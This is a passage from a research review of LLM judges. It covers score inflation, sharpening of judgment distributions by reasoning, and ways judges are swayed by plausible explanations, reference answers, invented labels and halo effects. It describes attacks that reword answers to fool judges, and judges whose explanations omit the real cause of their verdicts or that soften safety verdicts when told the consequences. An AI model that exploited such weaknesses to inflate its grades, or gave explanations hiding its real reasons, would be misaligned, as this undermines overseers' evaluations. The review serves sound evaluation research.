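Some of the most direct reports of judge models scoring too generously come from mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematical problems, used three judges to grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. If the three scores for a proof were close together, MathArena took the lowest, because in the team's experience judge models "tend to be overly generous". If they were further apart, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again, and MathArena took the lowest of the new scores. The team then reviewed every solution by hand.

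The judges' scores, as percentages of full marks, show where the generosity occurred:

| Proofs written by | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 overscored the weaker proofs, in the worst case by 19 percentage points, or about eight of the 42 points available. GPT-5.4 matched the reviewers' scores almost exactly. All three judges had a detailed rubric for each problem, so a rubric in the prompt did not prevent the overscoring. However, the reviewers could see the judges' explanations, so their scores are not fully independent.

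Taking the lowest score corrects for generosity whatever its cause, but it also lowers scores when no judge is generous. With three unbiased judges whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true one. In MathArena's case the correction was about right, giving Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 46.4%, compared with 47.0% in the human review. Nobody ran the judges with their reasoning turned off, so the results don't show whether reasoning contributed to the generosity.

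Judges also differ in leniency when a rubric leaves them only yes-or-no decisions. In *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models follow several instructions at once, three judges graded the same responses from 14 models. On average, 68.1% of responses passed with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap of about 7 percentage points barely affected the models' ranking, but it matters when quoting a single pass rate.

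The judges' decisions on individual rubric items were closer together than their pass rates. A response passed only if it met every item on its rubric, and the rubrics averaged 6.8 items. If the items were independent, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points per item would produce the 7-point gap. Xu and colleagues had no human verdicts on these items, so the most lenient judge may have been right and the other two overly strict.

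The most lenient judge in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, probably graded without extended reasoning. Xu and colleagues ran it as a judge at temperature 0 (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), and they note elsewhere that their provider requires a temperature of 1 for Claude models when thinking is on. GPT-OSS 120B, which cannot turn its reasoning off, was stricter. If reasoning inflated scores, we would expect the opposite, but these are different models and could differ in leniency for many other reasons.

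Comparisons between studies have the same problem. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yoshida in which two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, graded English-language essays less well than the ordinary model GPT-4o mini, partly because they tended to give higher scores than the experts. Sunkavalli's essay judges, which had no room to reason, were mostly too severe. This difference doesn't show that reasoning makes judges more generous, because the two studies also used different models, essays and human graders.

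Judge models can also score lower than human raters, with or without reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, on seven sets of human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. The ratings used graded scales. On six of the seven sets, all four models gave lower average scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics did not state. If so, the models would have scored too low however much they reasoned.

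### An experiment that would separate the causes

A test of the claim requires one judge and one set of items with human scores. It should independently vary whether the judge reasons before scoring and whether it works freely or follows a rubric. In the free condition, the prompt names only the quality to be scored and the scale. In the rubric condition, the judge assigns a level for each criterion in order, and a program adds up the levels. A judge can follow the rubric without reasoning by returning only the levels.

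This gives four combinations, each with its own signed bias. The numbers here are invented, for a quality scale of 1 to 10:

| | Score only | Reasoning first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Rubric-bound | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

This pattern should appear if unconstrained reasoning inflates scores and binding it to a rubric prevents the inflation. Reasoning adds 0.7 points when the judge is free and 0.1 when it is bound to the rubric, and the 0.6-point difference is the inflation the rubric prevents. If reasoning added 0.7 points in both rows, that would mean it inflates scores and the rubric does not help. If the two columns were the same but the top row were higher, the missing rubric would be raising the scores and reasoning would have no effect.

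The human scores cancel out of the last column. For the same n items,

change = (1/n) Σ (score after reasoning − score without it),

so researchers could measure the effect of reasoning on thousands of items that no human has graded. They need human scores to tell whether the change is an error or a correction. Tseng and colleagues' judge gave higher scores after a rationale and became more accurate, because it had started too low.

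An average over all items can still hide bias if reasoning leads a judge to invent errors in good translations and excuse real ones in bad translations, because the two effects may cancel out. Studies should therefore report the bias separately for good and poor items. They should sort the items by one human grader's scores and use another's as the reference, as in Sunkavalli's check on the English essays.

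A third row would test the most common kind of prompt, which includes a rubric but doesn't require the judge to follow it step by step. Zhan and colleagues' translation judges worked roughly this way. If the results resembled those in the free-reasoning row, including a rubric would not be enough, and the judge would have to be made to follow it step by step.

The effect of reasoning is hard to isolate because turning it on or off may change other settings too. The GPT-5.4 models that Frohn tested let users set the temperature only when reasoning is off. Temperature alone can make a large difference. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1. All the combinations should therefore run at the same temperature, with several repetitions to average out the randomness.

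Effort settings are also an unreliable guide to how much a model reasons. Frohn found that Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 716 reasoning tokens per item at medium effort but only 417 at high effort. Experiments should record token counts as well as the setting.

Frohn's data could fill part of the third row. Three GPT-5.4 models used a checklist in the prompt to grade 900 conversations with high-school mathematics students, without reasoning and at three levels of reasoning effort. Human graders had made 2,100 decisions on the same conversations. Frohn reports only how well the models agreed with the human graders, but the share of criteria that each model marked as met at each level would show whether reasoning raised its scores.

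## How does reasoning narrow the range of scores a judge considers?

Before a language model writes the next piece of text, it assigns a probability to every piece that could follow. When a judge model is about to write a score, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores are called the judgment distribution. A judge that gives a summary an 8 has usually assigned some probability to other scores too. A chain of thought tends to concentrate the probability on a single score, an effect known as sharpening.

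Reasoning narrows the range of scores because everything a judge writes affects what it is likely to write next. Suppose a judge grades a summary that is accurate but leaves out the cost of the project it describes. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 may all be plausible if the judge has to give one immediately. If it reasons first, it might begin with "The summary covers the main facts." The next sentence will probably agree with that one, and after a paragraph of praise an 8 is almost certain. If the judge had begun with the missing cost, a 6 might have become almost certain instead.

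### Why sharpening can move a score either way

There are two common ways to turn a judgment distribution into one score. If p(s) is the probability of score s, then

mean = Σ s × p(s)

mode = the score s with the largest p(s).

A judge that always prints its most likely score gives the mode. The mean uses all the probabilities and can fall between whole numbers. If the scores 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the mode is 8 and the mean is

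6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.5 = 7.3.

If a chain of thought moves all the probability to the mode, the mean rises from 7.3 to 8. Other distributions give other results, as these invented examples show:

| Probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 | Mean before | Mode | Mean after complete sharpening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 7.3 | 8 | 8 | +0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.7 | 6 | 6 | −0.7 |

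Sharpening alone should therefore distort scores without necessarily inflating them. It would raise the average only if most items look like the first row. A set of very good answers could fit that pattern, because when a judge's most likely score is 10 out of 10, all the remaining probability is on lower scores. On a set of very poor answers, the same arithmetic would lower the average. These predictions come from the arithmetic rather than from measurements.

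Sharpening also doesn't easily explain why Zhan and colleagues' judges were too harsh on error-free translations. Sharpening moves a judge towards the score it already finds most likely, so it could have made these judges harsher only if that score was below 0, the correct score.

Even complete sharpening can leave the average score unchanged. Suppose a judge grades the summary 100 times and writes a new chain of thought each time. Twenty chains lead to a 6, thirty to a 7 and fifty to an 8, each with near certainty. Every single judgment distribution is now sharp, but the average of the 100 scores is still 7.3. In general,

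average score = Σ P(c) × m(c),

where P(c) is the probability that the judge writes chain c and m(c) is the mean of the judgment distribution after that chain. Reasoning raises the average only if it leads to high scores more often than the judge's original probabilities implied.

The spread of the scores has two parts as well:

total variance = average variance within chains + variance between chains.

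In the example, reasoning has moved all of the variance (0.61) from the first part to the second. A researcher who looks only at the probabilities after one chain would therefore see no uncertainty, and would have to run the judge repeatedly to find it.

### The evidence from 2024 models

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured sharpening directly in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024 on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two benchmarks that check whether a judge prefers the better of two answers. The models judged either immediately or after writing a short explanation. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of its judgment distribution by 62%, from 0.103 to 0.039.

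Accuracy often fell when the spread of scores narrowed. When Wang and colleagues used the mean as the score, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring cases. The direction is fairly consistent, although the cases share models and test items and so are not independent. Reasoning helped when the judges ranked two answers directly instead of scoring them. This may be because a ranking has few possible outcomes, so sharpening removes less detail.

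Using the mode as the score discards most of the information in the distribution. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that different distributions can have the same mode, so answers that the judge rates differently get the same score. Suppose a second summary has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the scores 7, 8 and 9. Both summaries have a mode of 8, but the second has a mean of 8.2 and the first has a mean of 7.3. If both distributions put all their probability on 8, the means are equal too.

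These results show that reasoning can remove information from a judge's scores, but they don't show whether the scores became too high, because they measure only how accurately judges choose between answers. The judges wrote short explanations in response to a prompt, and models trained to reason at length might behave differently.

### Do reasoning models sharpen too?

Later tests found very strong sharpening in some reasoning models. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, used gpt-oss-120b to check factual claims against evidence. The judge wrote its reasoning and then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it wrote was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 cases, the judge chose "supported" or "refuted" although the reference verdict was "conflicting". "Conflicting" was not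 among the 20 most likely continuations in any of these cases.

Those probabilities greatly overstate how settled the verdicts were. Xu also had verdicts from the same model on a different server, with the same cases and prompt. The verdicts differed between the two servers in 62 of the 279 cases (22%). Small technical differences between the servers probably led to different chains of thought, each ending in near certainty. As in the summary example, the verdict was much less certain across chains than within a single chain. Xu did not run the judge without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the certainty came from the reasoning.

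*Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b. These judges compared two answers and could declare a tie. Once a judge had written its reasoning, the probabilities of the three verdicts were "sharply peaked". Weighting the verdicts by probability added little, so the researchers counted verdicts over several runs instead.

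Research on question answering shows that models become more certain of their answers as they reason. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes an experiment that cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B at several points and made the models answer immediately, eight times at each point. The answers varied less as the reasoning went on, and by the end they varied little, whether the final answer was right or wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that reads images and text had to reason and answer repeatedly while it could still see its earlier reasoning and answers. After one round, it was almost completely certain of its answer. When it answered questions about images incorrectly, it also tended to be more confident if its reasoning had mentioned the answer more often.

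Narrowing the range is useful when it leads to the right answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that reasoning moves abruptly from an uncertain phase to a confident one, in which answers become highly accurate and stable. That helps a judge whose task has one correct result, such as checking a sum. It helps less when reasonable graders would give an essay anything from 6 to 8, because a judge that is certain of an 8 has lost information about their disagreement.

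However, sharpening does not occur in every model. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports how well the uncertainty in a model's answers separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 0.492, so its answer probabilities had become useless for this purpose, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking still scored 0.716. Both models were answering questions about images, not grading, but the difference suggests that developers need to measure sharpening for each judge.

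The effect of reasoning also depends on what the model is reasoning about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the share of people who would give a text a certain label, such as hate speech. It compared ordinary models with and without a chain of thought, and also compared ordinary models to DeepSeek-R1 models built on the same base models. On texts that human annotators disagreed about, a chain of thought improved the ordinary models' predictions in 70% of 50 comparisons. The R1 models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18%, and forcing them to think longer rarely helped.

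A chain of thought can cover several views without settling on one if the task is to describe them. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one correct answer makes this harder. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed, and in 85% of them R1's reasoning assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same objective way. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because predicting how people will disagree is a different task from scoring an answer.

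### Reading out the mean

The simplest response to sharpening is to use the mean instead of the printed score. Wang and colleagues found that the mean consistently beat the mode, whether judges scored one answer, compared two or ranked a list. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found the same in most of its tests of small judges, which covered 30 combinations of model and dataset.

The mean has a mathematical advantage if large errors matter more than small ones. Suppose the probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 correctly describe how likely human graders are to give 6, 7 and 8. A judge that answers 8 has an expected squared error of

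0.2 × (8 − 6)² + 0.3 × (8 − 7)² + 0.5 × (8 − 8)² = 1.1.

A score of 7.3 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.61. The mode is better only if the goal is to match the human score exactly as often as possible.

Taking the mean can't recover information that a chain of thought has already removed. If the final probability of an 8 is 0.99998, the mean and the mode are practically identical. Computing the mean also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

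### Averaging several runs

Running the judge several times recovers the spread between reasoning chains and needs no access to probabilities. If five runs give 8, 8, 7, 8 and 6, the average is 7.4. A majority vote over the same runs gives 8, which discards the information from the lower scores.

Running the judge more often can even make a majority vote worse. Dadkhahi and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the first answer was better, −1 if the second was better and 0 for a tie, and measured the average distance from the reference verdict. They compared majority voting with a method of their own that uses the full count of verdicts. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where lower is better:

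| Task | Majority, 4 runs | Majority, 12 runs | Full count, 4 runs | Full count, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.414 |

The last two tasks come from RewardBench 2, a collection of six tests. On all six, majority voting got worse with more runs, while the new method improved. A likely explanation is that when a judge reaches the wrong verdict in most of its chains, adding votes makes that verdict more certain to win.

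The new method converts the counts into probabilities, using a small set of items with known verdicts. It then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 that the first answer is better, 0.35 for a tie and 0.20 that the second is better. Choosing the first answer has an expected error of 0.35 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.75, because choosing the wrong winner counts double. Declaring a tie has an expected error of 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so the method declares a tie, even though a majority vote would pick the first answer.

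Part of the improvement comes from the known verdicts, which correct for a judge that declares too many or too few ties. This matters because slight changes to the prompt moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties from 12.4% to 37.6%. The spread between runs therefore reflects the prompt as well as real doubt about the answers.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the runs share. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compares a GPT-5 judge with groups of human raters. Adding more people to a group brought its average much closer to the average of the other raters, but averaging several runs of GPT-5 helped only modestly. Runs of the same model have more mistakes in common than different people do, which is why repeated scoring didn't make Sunkavalli's essay judges more accurate. The runs may also differ very little, as in Lin's study, where the judges repeated their grades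 more closely at higher effort.

### Training on the expected score

Developers can also train a judge so that its mean is accurate after it has reasoned. Standard training rewards the judge only for the probability it gives to the correct score. Suppose the correct score is 1 and the judge gives it a probability of 0.6. Standard training applies the same penalty whether the remaining 0.4 is on 2 or on 5, although the mean is 1.4 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

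Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, added a penalty for the distance between the mean and the correct score. For an item x with correct score y\* and chain of thought c, the training loss is

λ × (Σ y × p(y | x, c) − y\*)² − log p(c, y\* | x).

The sum is the judge's mean score after the chain. In the example above, the squared error is 0.16 if the remaining probability is on 2 and 2.56 if it is on 5. The second term trains the judge to write the chain and the correct score, and λ sets the balance between the terms.

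The training has two stages because a judge must be able to score from its own reasoning. In the first stage, the judge learns from chains of thought written by GPT-4. Its scores on the training data then had a root mean square error of 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's chains, but 0.63 when it wrote its own. In the second stage, the developers start again from the original model and train it on chains written by the first-stage judge. This removed the gap, and the error was 0.45 in both cases.

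Chiang, Lee and Lukasik tested the method on four sets of chatbot answers with scores from 1 to 5. These are the average Pearson correlations with the reference scores for judges based on Mistral 7B:

| Training | Score used | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Printed score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Expected score | Mean | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped under both kinds of training, whereas it did not help in most of the scoring cases Wang and colleagues tested. But training on the expected score helped more than reasoning did. A judge trained this way that scored without reasoning beat a judge that had standard training and reasoned first.

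Another of their comparisons shows that a chain of thought doesn't always remove all the useful spread. They trained a judge in the standard way on chains written by the first-stage judge, and let it reason before scoring. Its printed scores had a correlation of 0.521 with the reference scores, while the means of its judgment distributions had a correlation of 0.617. The probabilities it gave to other scores after reasoning must therefore have carried information.

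Averaging up to five chains made little difference with TRACT, while the judge with standard training improved as the number of chains grew. A single run of TRACT still did better than several runs of that judge.

*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to match the whole distribution of human scores instead of a single number. This preserves disagreement between graders but requires several human scores per item. TRACT needs only one score per item, and in these experiments GPT-4 supplied the training scores. A judge trained on those scores will also learn any leniency or severity in them.

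## How can a judge's own reasons lead its score astray?

Sharpening explains why a judge settles on one score, but whether that score is wrong depends on what the judge writes in its reasons and what it bases them on. A judge may accept a fluent argument in the answer it is grading, or rely too heavily on one source, such as a reference answer. It may also give reasons that differ from what led to its verdict, or judge several criteria by one overall impression. Most experiments on these problems didn't compare judging with and without reasoning.

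### Fluent arguments in the answer

Many answers come with a supporting argument, such as the steps in a student's solution or a reasoning model's chain of thought. A judge that can't check the answer directly may instead check whether the argument is coherent, but an argument can be coherent even if its first step is false. If the judge then writes its own reasons, it may repeat the argument and base its score on it.

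Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested the first part of this account in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had reasoning models answer factual and mathematical questions, 500 from each of four collections. Judge models then saw each question with either the answer alone or the answer and the reasoning behind it. The judges had to reply with only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if not.

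These are the shares of answers that five of the judges passed as certainly correct on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers (23.2% right), answer only | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers (46.4% right), answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | 46.6 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 93.2 | 61.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | 52.8 | 91.6 |
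| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | 46.0 | 95.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 48.8 | 69.8 |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the two small judges much more lenient. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter, taking it from passing 19.8 percentage points too many answers to passing 4.4 too few. The stronger judges apparently found mistakes in the reasoning and used them as evidence against the answers. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made every judge more lenient. GPT-4o passed 6.4 points too many of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers without the reasoning and 45.2 too many with it. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong.

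They also tested what made the reasoning persuasive by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as the temperature at which water freezes, without changing the answers. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% when the sentences came at the start and to 86.0% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and 39.2%, respectively. False sentences usually lowered the pass rate further, although adding more of them had no consistent effect. The judges were responding to how the reasoning read, which is partly reasonable because a stray remark about freezing water suggests that something went wrong.

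Agreement with an answer key can hide this kind of leniency. On easy mathematics problems where 94.0% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, because the model passed 99.0% of the answers. On harder problems where half the answers were wrong, seeing the reasoning raised its pass rate from 70.7% to 92.1% and lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

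Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect when they tested 14 judges on questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The judges saw 96 wrong and 84 right answers. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 28.6% when they also saw the answerer's chain of thought. The share of right answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 11.7%.

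A judge that accepts more answers may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may have lowered its bar for both. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. Let W be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then

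discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

threshold = ½ × (z(W) + z(R)).

A lower threshold means that the judge accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, the threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.88, while discrimination changes little, from 0.54 to 0.62. Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge and found the same pattern. The threshold fell by 0.45 on average, with no clear change in discrimination. The explanations made the judges more lenient without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the change would have been hard to see from accuracy alone.

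The explanation had this effect only when it supported the answer. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna rejected fewer on a second set of images.

Good presentation may also make judges of computer code too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes three codebases in which judges gave too much credit for clear names and helpful comments and too little weight to defects that would appear only when the code ran. Three cases can't show how common the problem is.

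### Relying on one source

A judge's prompt may include a reference answer as well as the answer it is scoring. Comparing the two is easier than assessing the answer independently, so the judge's reasons can become a list of similarities and differences. The judge then scores answers that resemble the reference too high and good answers that take a different approach too low.

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on 1,056 pairs of answers. They had another model reword the worse answer in each pair to resemble a reference answer without improving its content. They then measured how often each judge gave the better answer the higher score, with and without the reference in the prompt.

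The reference raised the accuracy of all six judges on the original pairs, by 0.57 to 4.74 percentage points, but lowered it for all six on the reworded pairs, by 0.19 to 4.50 points. The consistent direction is good evidence that a reference can mislead a judge, but some of the effects are tiny, with the 0.19-point drop amounting to only about two pairs.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues found larger effects but is harder to interpret. An attacker model took key events from a reference story and added them to another story, and the attack succeeded if the judge's score rose by at least half a point. A different attack tried to improve the story on only one criterion. The table shows how often the score rose by that much:

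| Judge | Unaltered story | Reference events added | One criterion improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 45% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 19% | 52% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 8% | 53% | 34% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable. But some scores rose even when nobody had altered the story, and this happened more often with QwQ-32B than with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. After subtracting those cases, adding reference events had nearly the same effect on both models, 33 percentage points on QwQ-32B and 30 on Qwen2.5-32B. The difference is larger between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 45 points, and its counterpart DeepSeek-V3, at 37. Differences in training could explain even that gap, as in Zhan and colleagues' comparison.

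Some of the higher scores may not be mistakes. In one example, the attacker replaced an anonymous traveller with a troubled woman carrying a blank journal, and QwQ-32B's score rose from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues consider the new version worse because it spells out what the original left mysterious. But they report no human grades for it, and some readers might prefer a story with a clearer main character.

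Li and colleagues also publish one judge's chain of thought. The judge graded an invented conversation between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games* for character fidelity, or how well the characters matched their profiles from the book. The prompt also included the original scene. Katniss says almost nothing in that scene but asks questions in the new conversation, and the judge treated this difference as the most serious flaw. All six flaws it listed rest at least partly on a comparison with the original scene. The judge made these comparisons even though, according to the researchers, the prompt had warned it that references might contain errors.

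A character can behave differently in a new conversation and still be believable, so the judge may have been too harsh. But the rubric partly required this comparison, because it listed reactions that contrast with those in the reference conversation as a flaw under character fidelity. The judge may therefore have been following instructions. The example is also a single transcript, with no second run without the original scene, so the idea that the reference distorted the score is an inference from reading it.

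*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether a warning helps judges use an incomplete record. Four judges checked whether documents were current, using the texts and a record with gaps in it. With the record in the prompt, judges missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three judges caught most of these faults again, but their false alarms also returned to about the level seen without the record. These judges seem to have switched from the record to the texts instead of weighing both for each document. The fourth judge, a Gemma model, never caught more than 5 of the 24 faults that the gaps concealed.

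Relying on a reference can make a judge too harsh as well as too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that failed an AI agent because the agent's explanation of a defect didn't mention a detail in the reference explanation. Comparing explanations this way can penalise an agent that correctly describes the same defect in different terms. References still clearly help, since they improved accuracy on the original pairs, and Lin's exam graders were more generous without an official answer.

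### Reasons that leave out the cause

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that determined the verdict. A judge might prefer a story because of a label attached to it but give the story's pacing as the reason. Someone checking that explanation could find it reasonable and miss the bias.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers gave each text an invented label stating either when it was written (1950 or 2025) or who wrote it (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source). They then swapped the two labels and repeated the comparison. The texts didn't change, so a judge that considered only their quality would have given the same verdicts.

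GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of the pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42%, a drop of 30 percentage points and the largest shift in the study. Labelling an answer as an expert's instead of an unknown source's shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. Gemini's verdicts shifted most, by 22 points, towards stories labelled as a human's over those labelled as a language model's. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any of its explanations.

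The prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation second, so the explanations couldn't have affected the verdicts. The experiment shows that a judge's explanation can leave out the real cause of its verdict, but not that writing the explanation made the verdict worse. It also can't show score inflation, because the judging was pairwise.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with six judges, found that some judges do mention the labels. On the Reddit answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but swapping the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of explanations, and their verdicts shifted by 31 and 29 points.

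The opposite happened with labels for the author's ethnicity. Qwen3 235B mentioned the label in 46% of its explanations of the Reddit verdicts, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls it "outcome anchoring" when an irrelevant cue changes the verdict and "rationale anchoring" when it changes the explanation. Judges can show either effect without the other, so their explanations are a poor guide to what caused their verdicts.

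The same can happen when a judge gives its reasons before its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that judges tended to soften their safety verdicts when told what would happen to the graded model as a result. A keyword search found no mention of these consequences in the reasoning model's chains of thought.

Even an unfaithful chain of thought could make a score less accurate. The judge's initial preference might determine which qualities it writes about, and sharpening could then turn a slight preference into a firm score. This could raise or lower the score, depending on the preference. None of these experiments tests that sequence.

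### Criteria that merge

Criteria merge through halo, when one general impression affects every score. Take the museum's reply to a visitor, which gave a wrong opening time and a wrong ticket price. A judge that assesses each criterion on its own might give the reply 9 for friendliness, 8 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, an average of 6.3. If a general impression g influences each score with weight w, then

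new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × g

change in the average = w × (g − old average).

Suppose w is 0.5. If the judge starts by writing about the friendly tone and forms an impression of 9, the scores become 9, 8.5 and 5.5, and the average rises to 7.7. If it starts with the wrong opening time and forms an impression of 2, the average falls to 4.2. Merging the criteria raises the average only when the impression is higher than the average of the separate scores. It always makes the scores more alike, which hides how much weaker the answer is on accuracy than on the other criteria.

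Li and colleagues tested whether judges merge criteria by using an attack that tried to improve a story on one criterion. The attack succeeded in 14% to 26% of cases after the results for unaltered stories were subtracted. They attribute this to the criteria merging. But a judge that kept the criteria separate would also raise its overall score if the story had really improved on one of them. Merging would raise the scores on criteria where the story hadn't changed, and the published results don't include those scores.

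In another experiment, they measured how many issues judges find when assessing several criteria together, using role-play dialogues with up to 20 known issues. The number of issues the judges found stopped rising at about 15. If each issue lowers the score by one point, a judge that finds 15 of 20 scores the dialogue five points too high. When the judges assessed one criterion at a time, this limit disappeared, but they reported one or two issues in dialogues that had none. Zhan and colleagues' translation judges also reported errors in error-free text.

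This shows a drawback of assessing many criteria together, but a judge could also stop at 15 issues because it loses track of a long list. Sunkavalli's measurements of halo are more direct evidence of merging. They came from score-only judges, so merging doesn't require a chain of thought. It is still unclear whether a chain of thought makes merging worse.

### What a chain of thought adds

Most of these problems occur without a chain of thought. Tu and colleagues' judges wrote no reasons, and the judges in *The Silent Judge* wrote theirs after the verdict. A judge that writes no reasons would probably also rely too much on a reference, because it reads the reference either way.

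Cai and colleagues did vary whether the judge reasoned. Six open-weight judges rated the answers to the image questions on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", either immediately or after reasoning step by step. These are the average ratings, with 0 for "definitely incorrect" and 1 for "definitely correct":

| | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with the answerer's chain of thought | Right answer alone | Right answer with the answerer's chain of thought |
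|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning first | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Reasoning made the judges more lenient here, raising the ratings in every column. With 0 as the correct rating for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, the signed bias for answers without an explanation rose from +0.15 to +0.21. Reasoning also gave little protection against a persuasive answer. The answerer's chain of thought raised the ratings of wrong answers by less when the judge reasoned first, but with or without that chain of thought, those ratings were higher than when the judge didn't reason.

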